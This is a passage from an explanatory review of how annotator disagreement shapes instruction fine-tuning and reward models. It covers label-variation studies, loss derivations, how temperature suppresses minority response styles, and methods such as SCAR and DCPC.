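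*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* provides more detail because its annotators wrote text as well as choosing labels. In one of its two datasets, four people read pairs of sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer in their own words. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. Their writing also differed. One wrote the longest explanations on average, while another, who chose the "neutral" label most often, used the most first-person language and the most modal words, such as "might". To check whether these differences were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the four annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. The real annotators differed from each other much more than the shuffled ones did.

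The researchers then trained a classifier to identify who wrote an explanation. They converted each explanation and its label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted as much as they could of what came from the sentences being explained. The classifier identified the writer of a single explanation 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by one person, it was right 96 percent of the time. Averaging helps because a single explanation mostly reflects its subject, while the writer's habits recur across many explanations. The annotators were even easier to tell apart in the second dataset, in which four people scored how closely sentences paraphrased each other.

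Telling four people apart is much easier than telling forty apart, and explaining a label is a narrower task than answering a user. A recognisable habit is also not necessarily a preference. Someone who writes long explanations may prefer to read short ones, or may be happy to write short ones if the guidelines require it. The result makes it unlikely that all the variation is random noise, but an annotator who misreads the guidelines in the same way every time will look as consistent as one with firm preferences.

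### Why people apply safety policies differently

Consistent misreadings do happen. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined the 43,050 safety labels in DICES, whose annotators had to judge the chatbot's response rather than the user's message. For each annotator, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted which conversations that person would label unsafe. A rule might flag conversations in which the user states a falsehood as fact and the chatbot changes the subject. They also fitted rules to safety experts' labels and looked at where the experts' rules differed from the annotators'.

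They sort the differences into three causes, which correspond fairly closely to error, ambiguity and conflicts of value:

- **Operational failure.** Some annotators labeled conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. They had judged the whole conversation instead of the response, and clearer instructions should correct this.
- **Policy ambiguity.** Some annotators thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject without objecting to what the user had said. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions that invited more discussion of a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.
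- **Value pluralism.** Demographic groups differed in which responses they found acceptable. One user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to label this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

In this case the ambiguity lies in the guidelines rather than the user's request. Asking the user what they meant would not help, but revising the guidelines might. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and values is often blurred, because clarifying guidelines requires a choice about values. For instance, whoever writes a rule against offensive language has to decide whether a teacher may quote it.

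The fitted rules, like bare demonstrations, do not show an annotator's reasons. The researchers also warn against treating demographic groups as causes or using them to predict an individual's views.

They then compared the rules for each group with rules fitted to the majority vote of all annotators. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained only on the majority's labels would not learn about these objections.

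### Reward models and divided opinion

A reward model could in principle preserve some of this information by giving two responses similar scores when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences* with the standard Bradley–Terry method, which turns the difference between two scores *r* into a probability that an annotator will prefer response A to response B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

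Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a large difference gives one near 0 or 1. If annotators were evenly divided between the terse and detailed explanations of inflation, a well-calibrated reward model would give a probability close to 0.5.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small openly released language model, and tested them on held-out pairs. The model trained on MultiPref's majority votes gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed, 0.80 when they diverged, and 0.82 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's lowered these figures to 0.67, 0.66 and 0.69, so the model was less confident overall but still about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the majority-vote model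 was slightly less confident about pairs where annotators diverged (0.72) than about pairs where they agreed (0.75).

This finding is a more serious problem for the single-target assumption than disagreement alone, because it shows that the distinction between choices annotators agree on and choices they dispute is lost in training. However, the finding concerns reward models, so it does not show that training on demonstrations has the same effect.

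Zhang and colleagues also tried models that predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number. They measured how well each model identified pairs on which annotators strongly diverged, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard models scored 0.44 to 0.49. The best model that predicted a spread scored 0.62 on MultiPref and was as accurate as the standard models at predicting which response people preferred. On HelpSteer2, another model of this kind scored 0.65. The text and labels therefore contain some information about where annotators disagree, but the models still miss many disagreements.

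Language models that act as judges had the same difficulty. On MultiPref, a judge model declared a winner in 74 percent of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73 percent of pairs on which they agreed. Judges also favored responses that covered several interpretations of an unclear request, giving them an average of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for responses that asked the user to clarify. A model that asked whether the user meant inflation in economics or in cosmology would tend to score lower than one that covered both meanings.

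Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness on open-ended questions. Reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well where annotators' preferences differed, even when the responses were similar in overall quality.

### Evidence that the differences are limited

Other findings suggest that a single target may be a reasonable approximation. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, argue that a few categories account for most of what people want. They took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between responses from two models, and had GPT-4o suggest why each person made their choice, which produced 4,469 distinct reasons. After they grouped similar ones and dropped rare groups, 21 categories covered more than 89 percent of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48 percent of comparisons,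 thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent.

To check the reasons GPT-4o suggested, the researchers showed 50 people some of the comparisons and asked why somebody else might have made the recorded choice. These raters selected GPT-4o's reason over 70 percent of the time and "other" only 8 percent, so people seem to recognise the categories.

But people can draw on the same list of reasons and still want different responses. The list includes both thoroughness and conciseness, so it covers an annotator who prefers detail and one who prefers brevity, even though they disagree. The study also did not follow individuals across many choices, which would show whether each person weights the categories in a consistent way of their own. It removed ties, where a preference was absent or weak, and used a model to infer motives that the original users had never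 stated. Its result is better evidence that a short list of dimensions could describe the differences between people than that those differences are small.

The severity of disagreements is a better indication of how much annotators differ. In the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev, 72 percent of paired ratings were identical or one point apart on the five-point scale. Students chose opposite responses in only 19 percent of direct comparisons, since in many mismatches one of the two students had no preference. When the researchers removed the items with gaps of three or four points, kappa rose to about 0.7 for both tasks. Removing the largest disagreements is bound to increase agreement, which partly explains the rise, but the rise also shows that a fairly small share of items accounts for much of the disagreement.

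*Diverging Preferences* reports similar results when strong disagreements are separated from weak ones. In its test sets, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 74 of 500 pairs from MultiPref (about one in seven) and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2 (about one in eight). MultiPref's headline figure of 39 percent also partly reflects the number of annotators, because four people have more chances to disagree than two.

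Mild disagreement about length or format may matter little to a developer choosing a default style. Strong disagreement about one pair in eight is harder to dismiss, particularly if the same people are in the minority each time, and an average kappa doesn't measure whether they are.

### The shortage of evidence on demonstrations

Nearly all these measurements are of people judging finished responses, but the claim about instruction fine-tuning is mainly about people writing them. Few studies have several people write demonstrations for the same assistant prompts, and the closest substitutes were made for other purposes.

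Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) each answered the same 100 prompts for *NoveltyBench*, giving eight human answers per prompt. Their answers varied more than those of most of the 20 language models they tested. Because all eight worked or studied at one university, they regard this result as an approximate lower limit on human diversity. But they chose prompts that invite different answers, such as requests for a riddle or the name of an African capital, and two people who name different capitals do not necessarily have different preferences. The researchers also set out to ignore differences in style, tone and length, so their measure excludes much of the difference between the terse and detailed explanations of inflation.

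*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) likewise found that people's responses to creativity tests varied more than those of language models. The difference remained when the researchers compared only one-word answers, so it did not depend on the layout of the responses. However, creativity tests reward unusual ideas, while an assistant's users often want the ordinary answer.

In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared several human texts for the same input in four tasks. The texts varied little in words, grammar and meaning in translation and sentence simplification, where the writer has to preserve the content. They varied most in conversational replies. Stories fell in between, with varied content but fairly similar grammar. This suggests that a single target fits some instructions much better than others, since a request to translate a sentence leaves less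 room for preference than a request for advice.

Some of the variation in these datasets is between texts by the same person. For the conversations, two or three annotators each wrote up to three alternative replies. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that a single writer may also produce different texts when asked twice. They add that developers rarely use several human texts for one input during training, which helps explain why such data is hard to find.

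To measure from demonstrations how annotators' preferences differ, researchers would need the same group of people to answer many ordinary prompts, with a record of who wrote each answer. They could then clarify each request, show the writers one another's answers and let them revise their own. If the terse annotator read the full-page answer on inflation and still submitted one sentence, and did the same for interest rates and unemployment, that would be good evidence that the annotator prefers short answers.

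## What the training loss does with conflicting responses

The training loss in instruction fine-tuning does not require annotators to share a preference. When annotators write different responses to similar prompts, the model with the lowest possible loss gives each kind of response a probability equal to its share of the data. A model can therefore learn minority preferences but not show them in the text it generates, because common settings favor the most likely output.

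### The ideal solution

Suppose that a demonstration *y* for a prompt *x* is a series of tokens, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The cross-entropy loss on that demonstration is

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot. Adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, so *L* equals −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole response.

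Now suppose that many demonstrations answer prompts like "Explain inflation", and that a fraction *q*(*y* | *x*) of them consist of response *y*. The average loss is

−Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y* | *x*)

with the sum running over all responses. It is lowest when *p*(*y* | *x*) equals *q*(*y* | *x*) for every response. Any other choice raises the average loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match.

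Suppose the detailed annotator wrote 60 percent of these demonstrations, the terse one 30 percent and the cautious one 10 percent, and that each annotator has one fixed answer. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. If it gives the detailed answer a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, its average loss rises to 1.85. If it gives the terse and cautious answers zero probability, the loss is infinite. The loss therefore has no built-in assumption of a single preference, and it penalizes a model for committing to one when the data contains several.

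Real annotators don't repeat themselves word for word. If *p*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that annotator *i* would write response *y*, the ideal solution is a mixture:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*) *p*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

Here *w*ᵢ(*x*) is annotator *i*'s share of the examples for such prompts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for models that learn from simulated experts. An annotator's weight depends on how many of the examples they wrote, so someone who writes half the demonstrations about economics gets half the weight on that subject, no matter how many colleagues would have answered differently.

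This derivation contradicts the strict version of the claim in the NeurIPS paper by Zhang and colleagues. The assumption in training is instead that each preference deserves weight in proportion to how much text its holders happened to write.

### How a response stays in one style

A language model writes one token at a time, and the weights in the mixture change as it goes. If *h* is the text so far, annotator *i*'s weight becomes

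*w*ᵢ(*x*, *h*) = *w*ᵢ(*x*) *p*ᵢ(*h* | *x*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*x*) *p*ⱼ(*h* | *x*)

By Bayes' rule, annotators who were likely to write the text so far gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose the detailed annotator has a 20 percent chance of opening with "Inflation is the rate at which", the terse one 2 percent and the cautious one 1 percent. After those words, their weights move from 60, 30 and 10 percent to about 94, 5 and 1 percent.

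The ideal model therefore tends to finish a response in the style it started with, even though it never receives an annotator's name. It does not blend a one-line answer and a five-paragraph answer into a two-paragraph one. If ten users ask it to explain inflation, about six get a detailed answer, three a terse one and one a cautious one.

### How temperature removes minority styles

Developers can change these proportions without further training by adjusting the sampling temperature, τ. If we treat the choice of style as a single decision, each style's probability becomes proportional to *p*^(1/τ), where *p* is its original probability. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are squared to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the model approaches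 always choosing the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding.

| Setting | Detailed | Terse | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The same trained model produces all three rows. The smallest group loses the most, because the odds of a detailed answer over a cautious one rise from 6:1 to 36:1, while the odds of a detailed answer over a terse one rise only from 2:1 to 4:1.

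Real models apply the temperature to each token instead of choosing a style in one step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this is not equivalent to applying it to whole responses. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the token-level method compares next tokens without information about the answers they lead to. In its two-token example, applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token leaves a probability of 0.308 on answers whose first token has an uncertain continuation, while squaring the probabilities of the complete answers leaves 0.213.

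The difference can change which style greedy decoding produces. Suppose the terse and cautious annotators each have one fixed answer, but the detailed annotator alternates equally among three versions, giving each a probability of 20 percent. If the three versions open with the same word, that word has a probability of 60 percent and greedy decoding gives a detailed answer. If they open with three different words, the terse answer's opening is the most likely at 30 percent, so greedy decoding gives a terse answer even though the detailed annotator wrote twice as many responses as the terse one. Annotators who follow a template have an advantage over those who vary their wording, whatever their share of the data.

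### Low temperature as a vote

There are good reasons to lower the temperature. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can outperform every expert it imitates. In its theoretical setup, all experts receive the same range of inputs, and one expert, picked at random, answers each input. The model has unlimited data and can represent any distribution, so it learns an equally weighted mixture of the experts' answer distributions. A reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) scores each answer *y* to an input *x*.

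At a temperature of 1, this model cannot beat the best expert because its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards. At a low enough temperature, it beats the best expert if and only if greedy decoding does.

The paper proves that this happens in two cases. In the first, an expert who knows the right answer sometimes gives a random one instead, but the right answer is still the most likely. In the second, several experts each know their own subject and guess in the others. With five such experts and ten possible answers, the right answer gets a probability of 0.28 (0.2 from the specialist and 0.08 from the other four experts' guesses), while each wrong answer gets 0.08. Greedy decoding is therefore right in every subject, although each expert guesses in four subjects out of five. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though "plurality" would be more exact because 0.28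 is less than half.

They tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess, to predict the written record of a game character by character. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. They rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

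Lowering the first model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. The gain came mainly from large improvements in relatively few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The researchers suspect that the third model failed because stronger players make more similar moves, so fewer of their errors are independent and cancel out. They found less variety in the moves of higher-rated groups, but they measured it only in positions that many games share, and three models are too few to establish the cause.

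Abreu and colleagues, an overlapping group, found a much larger effect in a more artificial setting. They simulated experts who each got 20 percent of the facts about a fictional world right and made independent errors about the rest, then trained the small language model GPT-2 on their writing. With 100 experts, greedy decoding gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time, while at a temperature of 1 the model's accuracy stayed close to a single expert's. They warn that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote does not remove.

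### When the minority is not mistaken

Voting corrects errors because people who are right give the same answer, while people who are wrong often give different ones. *Transcendence* also uses a single reward function to score all answers in its proofs. Preferences may not meet either condition. Annotators who prefer cautious answers also agree with one another, and they may be reporting their preference correctly.

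Suppose users divide as the annotators do, and each is satisfied only with their preferred style. At a temperature of 1, the model gives a random user the right style 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Greedy decoding raises this to 60 percent, so the vote is an improvement on average, just as in chess. But users who want terse answers go from getting them 30 percent of the time to never, and those who want cautious answers go from 10 percent to never. Even at a temperature of 1, though, both groups get a style they don't want most of the time.

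In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found that small models learned to favor correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent when the errors were random, but 49 percent when one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

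Greedy decoding widened the gap. The models trained on random errors solved 53 percent of new problems, compared with 36 percent for those trained on false rules, partly because random errors spread their probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most probable one without a majority. Krestnikov also made the false rules more common than the correct ones. When false solutions made up 60 percent of the data, the models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of pairs. When they made up 80 percent, that figure rose to 90 percent.

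A consistent preference for caution is more like the false rule than the random errors, because a model can learn it. Training gives that preference a probability roughly equal to its share of the training responses, and low-temperature decoding then removes it from the output if that share is small. The comparison is loose, because the experiments used small models trained on synthetic mathematics, and the models favored the correct solution over one false rule of a different design.

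### Several writers or one changeable writer

Whether low temperature does any harm depends partly on why the responses vary. If one annotator wrote all three explanations of inflation and would be happy with any of them, always giving the most likely one does little harm. But if three annotators each prefer their own style, doing so overrides the preferences of two of them.

The loss has the same ideal solution in both situations because the shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent in each. With one demonstration per prompt and no record of who wrote it, the two situations can also produce identical datasets, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help tell them apart.

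Knowing which responses came from the same person helps. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, consider data that comes in groups, each produced by a single unknown source. If there are *m* sources, groups of 2*m* − 1 observations are always enough to determine every source's distribution and share, given enough groups. With groups of 2*m* − 2, some mixtures remain ambiguous. An instruction dataset that doesn't record who wrote each response has groups of one, but this guarantee would require groups of 5 responses for three annotators and groups of 79 for forty.

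These are worst cases. According to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020), groups of three are enough if the annotators' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Groups of two are enough under a stricter condition, which holds, for example, if every annotator sometimes uses a phrase that nobody else does. The theorems also assume that each group consists of repeated draws from one distribution. To apply them to answers on different subjects, a researcher would have to assume that an annotator's style carries over between subjects.

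A full-page response contains more evidence about its writer than a single label would. A model can learn from it that a writer who hedges in the first sentence tends to hedge in the last. But it cannot learn from that response whether the person who hedged about inflation also hedges about unemployment, which it would need to know to distinguish a preference from a passing mood. The classifier in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* needed many explanations by the same person to identify the writer reliably, and it had been trained on examples labeled by writer. A version that used a single explanation and the sentences it discussed, without subtracting the effect of the subject, picked the correct writer out of four only 42 percent of the time.

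Recording the share of annotators who chose each label doesn't solve the problem by itself. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined three datasets in which people labeled the emotions in a text. Vote shares show how often people chose each emotion, but not which annotators treat two emotions as compatible or which apply more labels than others. They can also hide missing data. In one dataset, three annotators labeled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One named an emotion in 1,593 passages, another in 1,369, and the third in only 184. Counting the third annotator's blanks as votes against an emotion would show disagreement that may not exist.

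### Departures from the ideal mixture

The derivation assumes that a model pools demonstrations from similar prompts, but a model that trains on the same data repeatedly can memorize them instead. If "Explain inflation" has one terse demonstration and "Explain interest rates" has one detailed demonstration, the model gets the lowest training loss by being certain of a terse answer to the first and a detailed answer to the second, rather than by mixing the two styles. That certainty reflects only which annotator happened to receive which prompt. OpenAI made 16 passes over the InstructGPT demonstrations, which gave the model ample opportunity to memorize them.

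Overconfidence of this kind appears even when there are only three possible answers. In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using one label per example. They compared the models' probabilities with the answers of 100 people per example. On two datasets, the average entropy of the people's answers, a measure of how widely they spread, was 0.56 and 0.73, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the models.

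Raising the temperature made the models' probabilities more like the people's but did not improve their choice of label. Replacing 10,000 examples with one label each with 1,000 examples that had ten labels each worked better. This cut the divergence between the models and the people by about 63 percent on one dataset and 78 percent on the other, and the models also chose the majority label more often. Part of the gain may have arisen because the new examples came from the same collection as the test. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a fixed budget could learn more about divided opinion by collecting several answers to some prompts than one answer to many.

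How the training code averages the loss can also change the shares, even if nobody intends it to. If every token counts equally, a terse demonstration and a detailed one have the same influence on how a response begins. If the code first averages the loss within each response, each token of a short response counts for more. Suppose the terse answer has 12 tokens and the detailed one has 400. Each opening token of the terse answer would then count about 33 times as much as one in the detailed answer. The ideal model would begin in the terse style far more often, even though the terse annotator wrote half as many demonstrations as the detailed one.

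Splitting topics unevenly between annotators adds another distortion. If the terse annotator received most of the economics prompts and the detailed annotator most of the history prompts, the model learns to answer economics questions briefly and history questions at length. Users may reasonably infer that economics needs shorter answers than history.

Such correlations can be useful. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained on data from two experts can outperform both at a temperature of 1 only if the expert who is better on a given input tends to be the one who wrote about it. If a lawyer writes most of the legal answers, the model's legal answers should be more accurate. But the model will also learn the lawyer's taste for caveats, and the data doesn't distinguish expertise from taste. These distortions, together with low-temperature decoding, may contribute to the narrow range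 of responses researchers have measured in tuned models.

### Training on every annotation

The most thorough test of whether models can learn from conflicting annotations comes from classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025), published in *Computational Linguistics*, compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using six performance measures. The tasks included detecting hate speech and misogyny, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding which areas of law apply to a person's problem. The study used models with roughly 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, Llama 3 with 8 billion.

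Two of the simplest methods, repeated labeling and soft labeling, did best overall. Repeated labeling treats every annotation as a separate training example, so the same text can appear several times with different labels. Soft labeling trains the model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. Both beat training on the majority label in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. They also generally did better than more elaborate methods, including some that gave annotators different weights.

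In theory, repeated labeling and soft labeling should give the same result, because averaging the loss over separate annotations is equivalent to using their shares as the target. In practice, repeated labeling did better with Llama on two of the datasets. The researchers suggest that large models benefit from being able to divide probability among labels gradually as they see one annotation at a time. They ruled out longer training as the explanation because soft labeling did not improve when given as many training steps. However, repeated labeling takes much more computation. One dataset has 100 annotations per text, which makes the training data 100 times larger.

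The figure of 68 out of 78 somewhat overstates the advantage of keeping annotations separate. Four of the six measures reward a model for matching the spread of human answers, which a model trained on majority labels cannot learn. Many of the exceptions came from the other two measures, which check only the most likely label. Kurniawan and colleagues also had practicing lawyers compare the models' outputs on the legal dataset. Among the Llama models, the lawyers' choices ranked soft labeling first of 13 methods, majority voting fourth and repeated labeling eighth. Among the smaller models, repeated labeling came sixth and majority voting eighth. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that a model can reproduce the spread of opinion without producing the output that experts find most accurate.

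The advantage also shrinks when the output is more complex than a label. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, used descriptions of legal problems in which lawyers had highlighted the passages that supported their choice of legal area. A model has to mark where each passage starts and ends, so the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. With the language model BERT, training on the words that most lawyers had highlighted scored 18.2 out of 100 for finding exact passages, compared with 11.8 for training on each lawyer's highlights separately. With the stronger model DeBERTaV3, the scores were 19.0 and 18.2, which the researchers regard as equal. Better models may therefore be less affected by conflicting examples, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

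A majority vote on whole free-text responses is usually impossible, because two people hardly ever answer a prompt in exactly the same words. Instruction fine-tuning already trains on each demonstration separately, so the choice between repeated labeling and majority voting doesn't arise in that form. The closest equivalent to a majority vote is to select one preferred response per prompt before training, which the label studies did not test.

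The data also differ, because the classification datasets had between 3 and 100 annotations per text on average, which exposed the models directly to disagreement about the same item. With one demonstration per prompt, a model has to infer disagreement from responses to different prompts, where a difference between writers can look like a difference between subjects. The success of repeated labeling shows that cross-entropy training can capture divided opinion when the data includes disagreement about the same item, but not that a model can reconstruct the division from one answer per question.

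## Keeping one target and correcting for annotator differences

One answer per question doesn't reliably show a model why annotators differ, so a developer may decide not to preserve their differences. The developer then picks one target, or estimates it from the data, and reduces the influence of examples that depart from it.

Keeping one target is often the right choice. Some requests leave little room for preference, and nobody benefits from a model that reproduces annotators' mistakes as often as they appear in the data. A single target may also make training more efficient. When demonstrations mix styles, part of the loss comes from uncertainty about which style comes next. If all annotators wrote in the same style, that part would disappear and every example would train the model to answer in that style.

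### Whether consistent demonstrations teach more

The idea became popular after Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations. They wanted varied prompts but uniform responses, in the style of a helpful AI assistant. They wrote 200 of the responses themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it, and took most of the others from websites. From the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they kept only answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any written in the first person. Both the terse explanation of inflation and the cautious one would have been too short.

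Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 65 percent of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and 43 percent against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is true, a small set of examples in one format should be enough for the later training.

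However, LIMA does not show how much of the benefit came from consistency. In the experiment closest to testing this, the researchers trained smaller models on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, either filtered or unfiltered. Filtering raised ChatGPT's average helpfulness rating by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6, but the filters selected for both quality and style. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. One model wrote nearly all of Alpaca's responses, so their style was presumably fairly uniform too, and LIMA's advantage probably had other causes.

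In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate consistency from quality. They divided style into linguistic form (such as sentence structure, punctuation and layout) and "instructional surprisal" (how unexpected a response's content is for a given instruction). When asked about sorting algorithms, for example, GPT-3.5 reliably suggests well-known ones such as merge sort, while some people suggest obscure ones.

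The researchers took prompts and human responses from LIMA's training data and produced two new versions of each response. A chat model rewrote the human response for the first version, which made the form more uniform but mostly preserved the ideas, and answered the prompt from scratch for the second. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the data, 407 examples in all, and had a larger Llama model compare its answers with GPT-4's, adjusting for length. The two measures of spread below are standard deviations, so lower numbers mean more consistent responses.

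| Responses used for training | Spread in word variety | Spread in surprisal | Helpfulness score | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.5 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 1.9% |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 18.4 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 3.6% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 16.1 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 5.7% |
| Human, rewritten by Llama 2 13B | 13.6 | 1.19 | 3.75 | 3.8% |
| Written by Llama 2 13B | 14.2 | 0.38 | 3.29 | 6.2% |

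GPT-3.5's own responses were about as helpful as the human ones, but fine-tuning on them gave three times the win rate. Li and colleagues conclude that, when quality is similar, more consistent responses produce better models.

But replacing human text with a model's changes more than its consistency. The judge was also a language model, and may prefer answers that resemble a language model's. The last row of the table fits this possibility, because Llama 2 13B's responses were less helpful than the human ones but still gave the highest win rate. Programming tests avoid the problem, since code either passes or fails. On these tests, training on GPT-3.5's responses instead of human ones raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.6 to 31.0 percent. Llama 2 13B's programming answers were consistent but often wrong, and a model trained on them solved 26.4 percent, so consistency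 did not make up for poor quality.

The experiment also compares many human writers with one model, but the comparison most relevant to annotators would be between many human writers and one human writer. A developer could train one model on demonstrations by the terse annotator alone and another on a mixture from all three annotators, using the same prompts and demonstrations of equal quality.

Li and colleagues also built a tool, SCAR, to pick consistent examples from a mixed dataset. They trained it to score a chat model's own responses highest, rewritten human responses next, and the human originals lowest, as long as both responses in a pair met a minimum standard of quality. A model trained on 5,000 examples that SCAR selected from 320,000 had a win rate of 5.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a model trained on the full set. For programming, training on 2,500 examples that SCAR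 selected from 13,000 raised the score from 37.9 to 40.1. When a single model had written all the responses, SCAR usually came within one to three percentage points of other selection methods, as one would expect if it helps mainly by removing differences in style.

In practice, SCAR scores a response as more consistent when it resembles the output of the chat model used to train it, which was usually GPT-3.5. A developer who uses SCAR is therefore also choosing whose style to keep. In one of the four settings tested, selecting the longest responses worked about as well. In the inflation example, selecting by length would keep the detailed annotator's work and discard everyone else's.

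More recent work adjusts how much a model learns from each example instead of discarding some. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, measure how unlikely each demonstration is under the model being trained, relative to the others in its batch. Demonstrations no more unlikely than average get full weight, while one that is a standard deviation more unlikely than average gets 37 percent of it. Later in training, the method can replace a few persistently unlikely demonstrations with the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 75.5 percent of a set of mathematics problems after this training, compared with 54.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.2 percent after an earlier method that reweights individual tokens.

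The researchers tested the method on mathematics, programming and mathematical questions with images, where answers are right or wrong. The method does not use annotators' identities. If cautious explanations are so rare that the model gives them low probability, it learns less from them, whether the caution is a mistake or a preference.

### Steering towards the dominant preference

Dynamic Cross-Layer Preference Correction (DCPC), the method in the NeurIPS paper by Zhang and colleagues, makes its correction inside the model. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. DCPC adjusts these hidden states using three components.

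The first is a "preference-sensitive similarity estimator", which detects mismatched cues in instructions. For instance, "Explain inflation" and "Give me a full account of inflation" are about the same subject but suggest different amounts of detail. A useful estimator would have to recognise both the shared subject and the difference in detail.

The second component, cross-layer prefix alignment, reconciles the different ways that layers represent the meaning of a text. In related methods, a prefix is a short series of learned vectors that the model processes along with the text. Alignment matters because a correction that suits one layer may not suit the next.

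The third is the Preference Correction Module, a small addition to the model that shifts its hidden states towards the "inferred dominant preference". If detailed answers were the dominant style in the inflation data, the module would make them more likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested DCPC with LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral-7B. They used five tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard sets of language-understanding tests, as well as the Alpaca data and six "preference-shifted" variants. Accuracy and similar measures rose by 4.0 to 6.7 points, and a "gpt-score" rose by 0.7.

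The variance between random seeds fell by up to 35 percent. A seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so lower variance means that the result depends less on those choices. A 35 percent drop in variance is a drop of about 19 percent in the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores.

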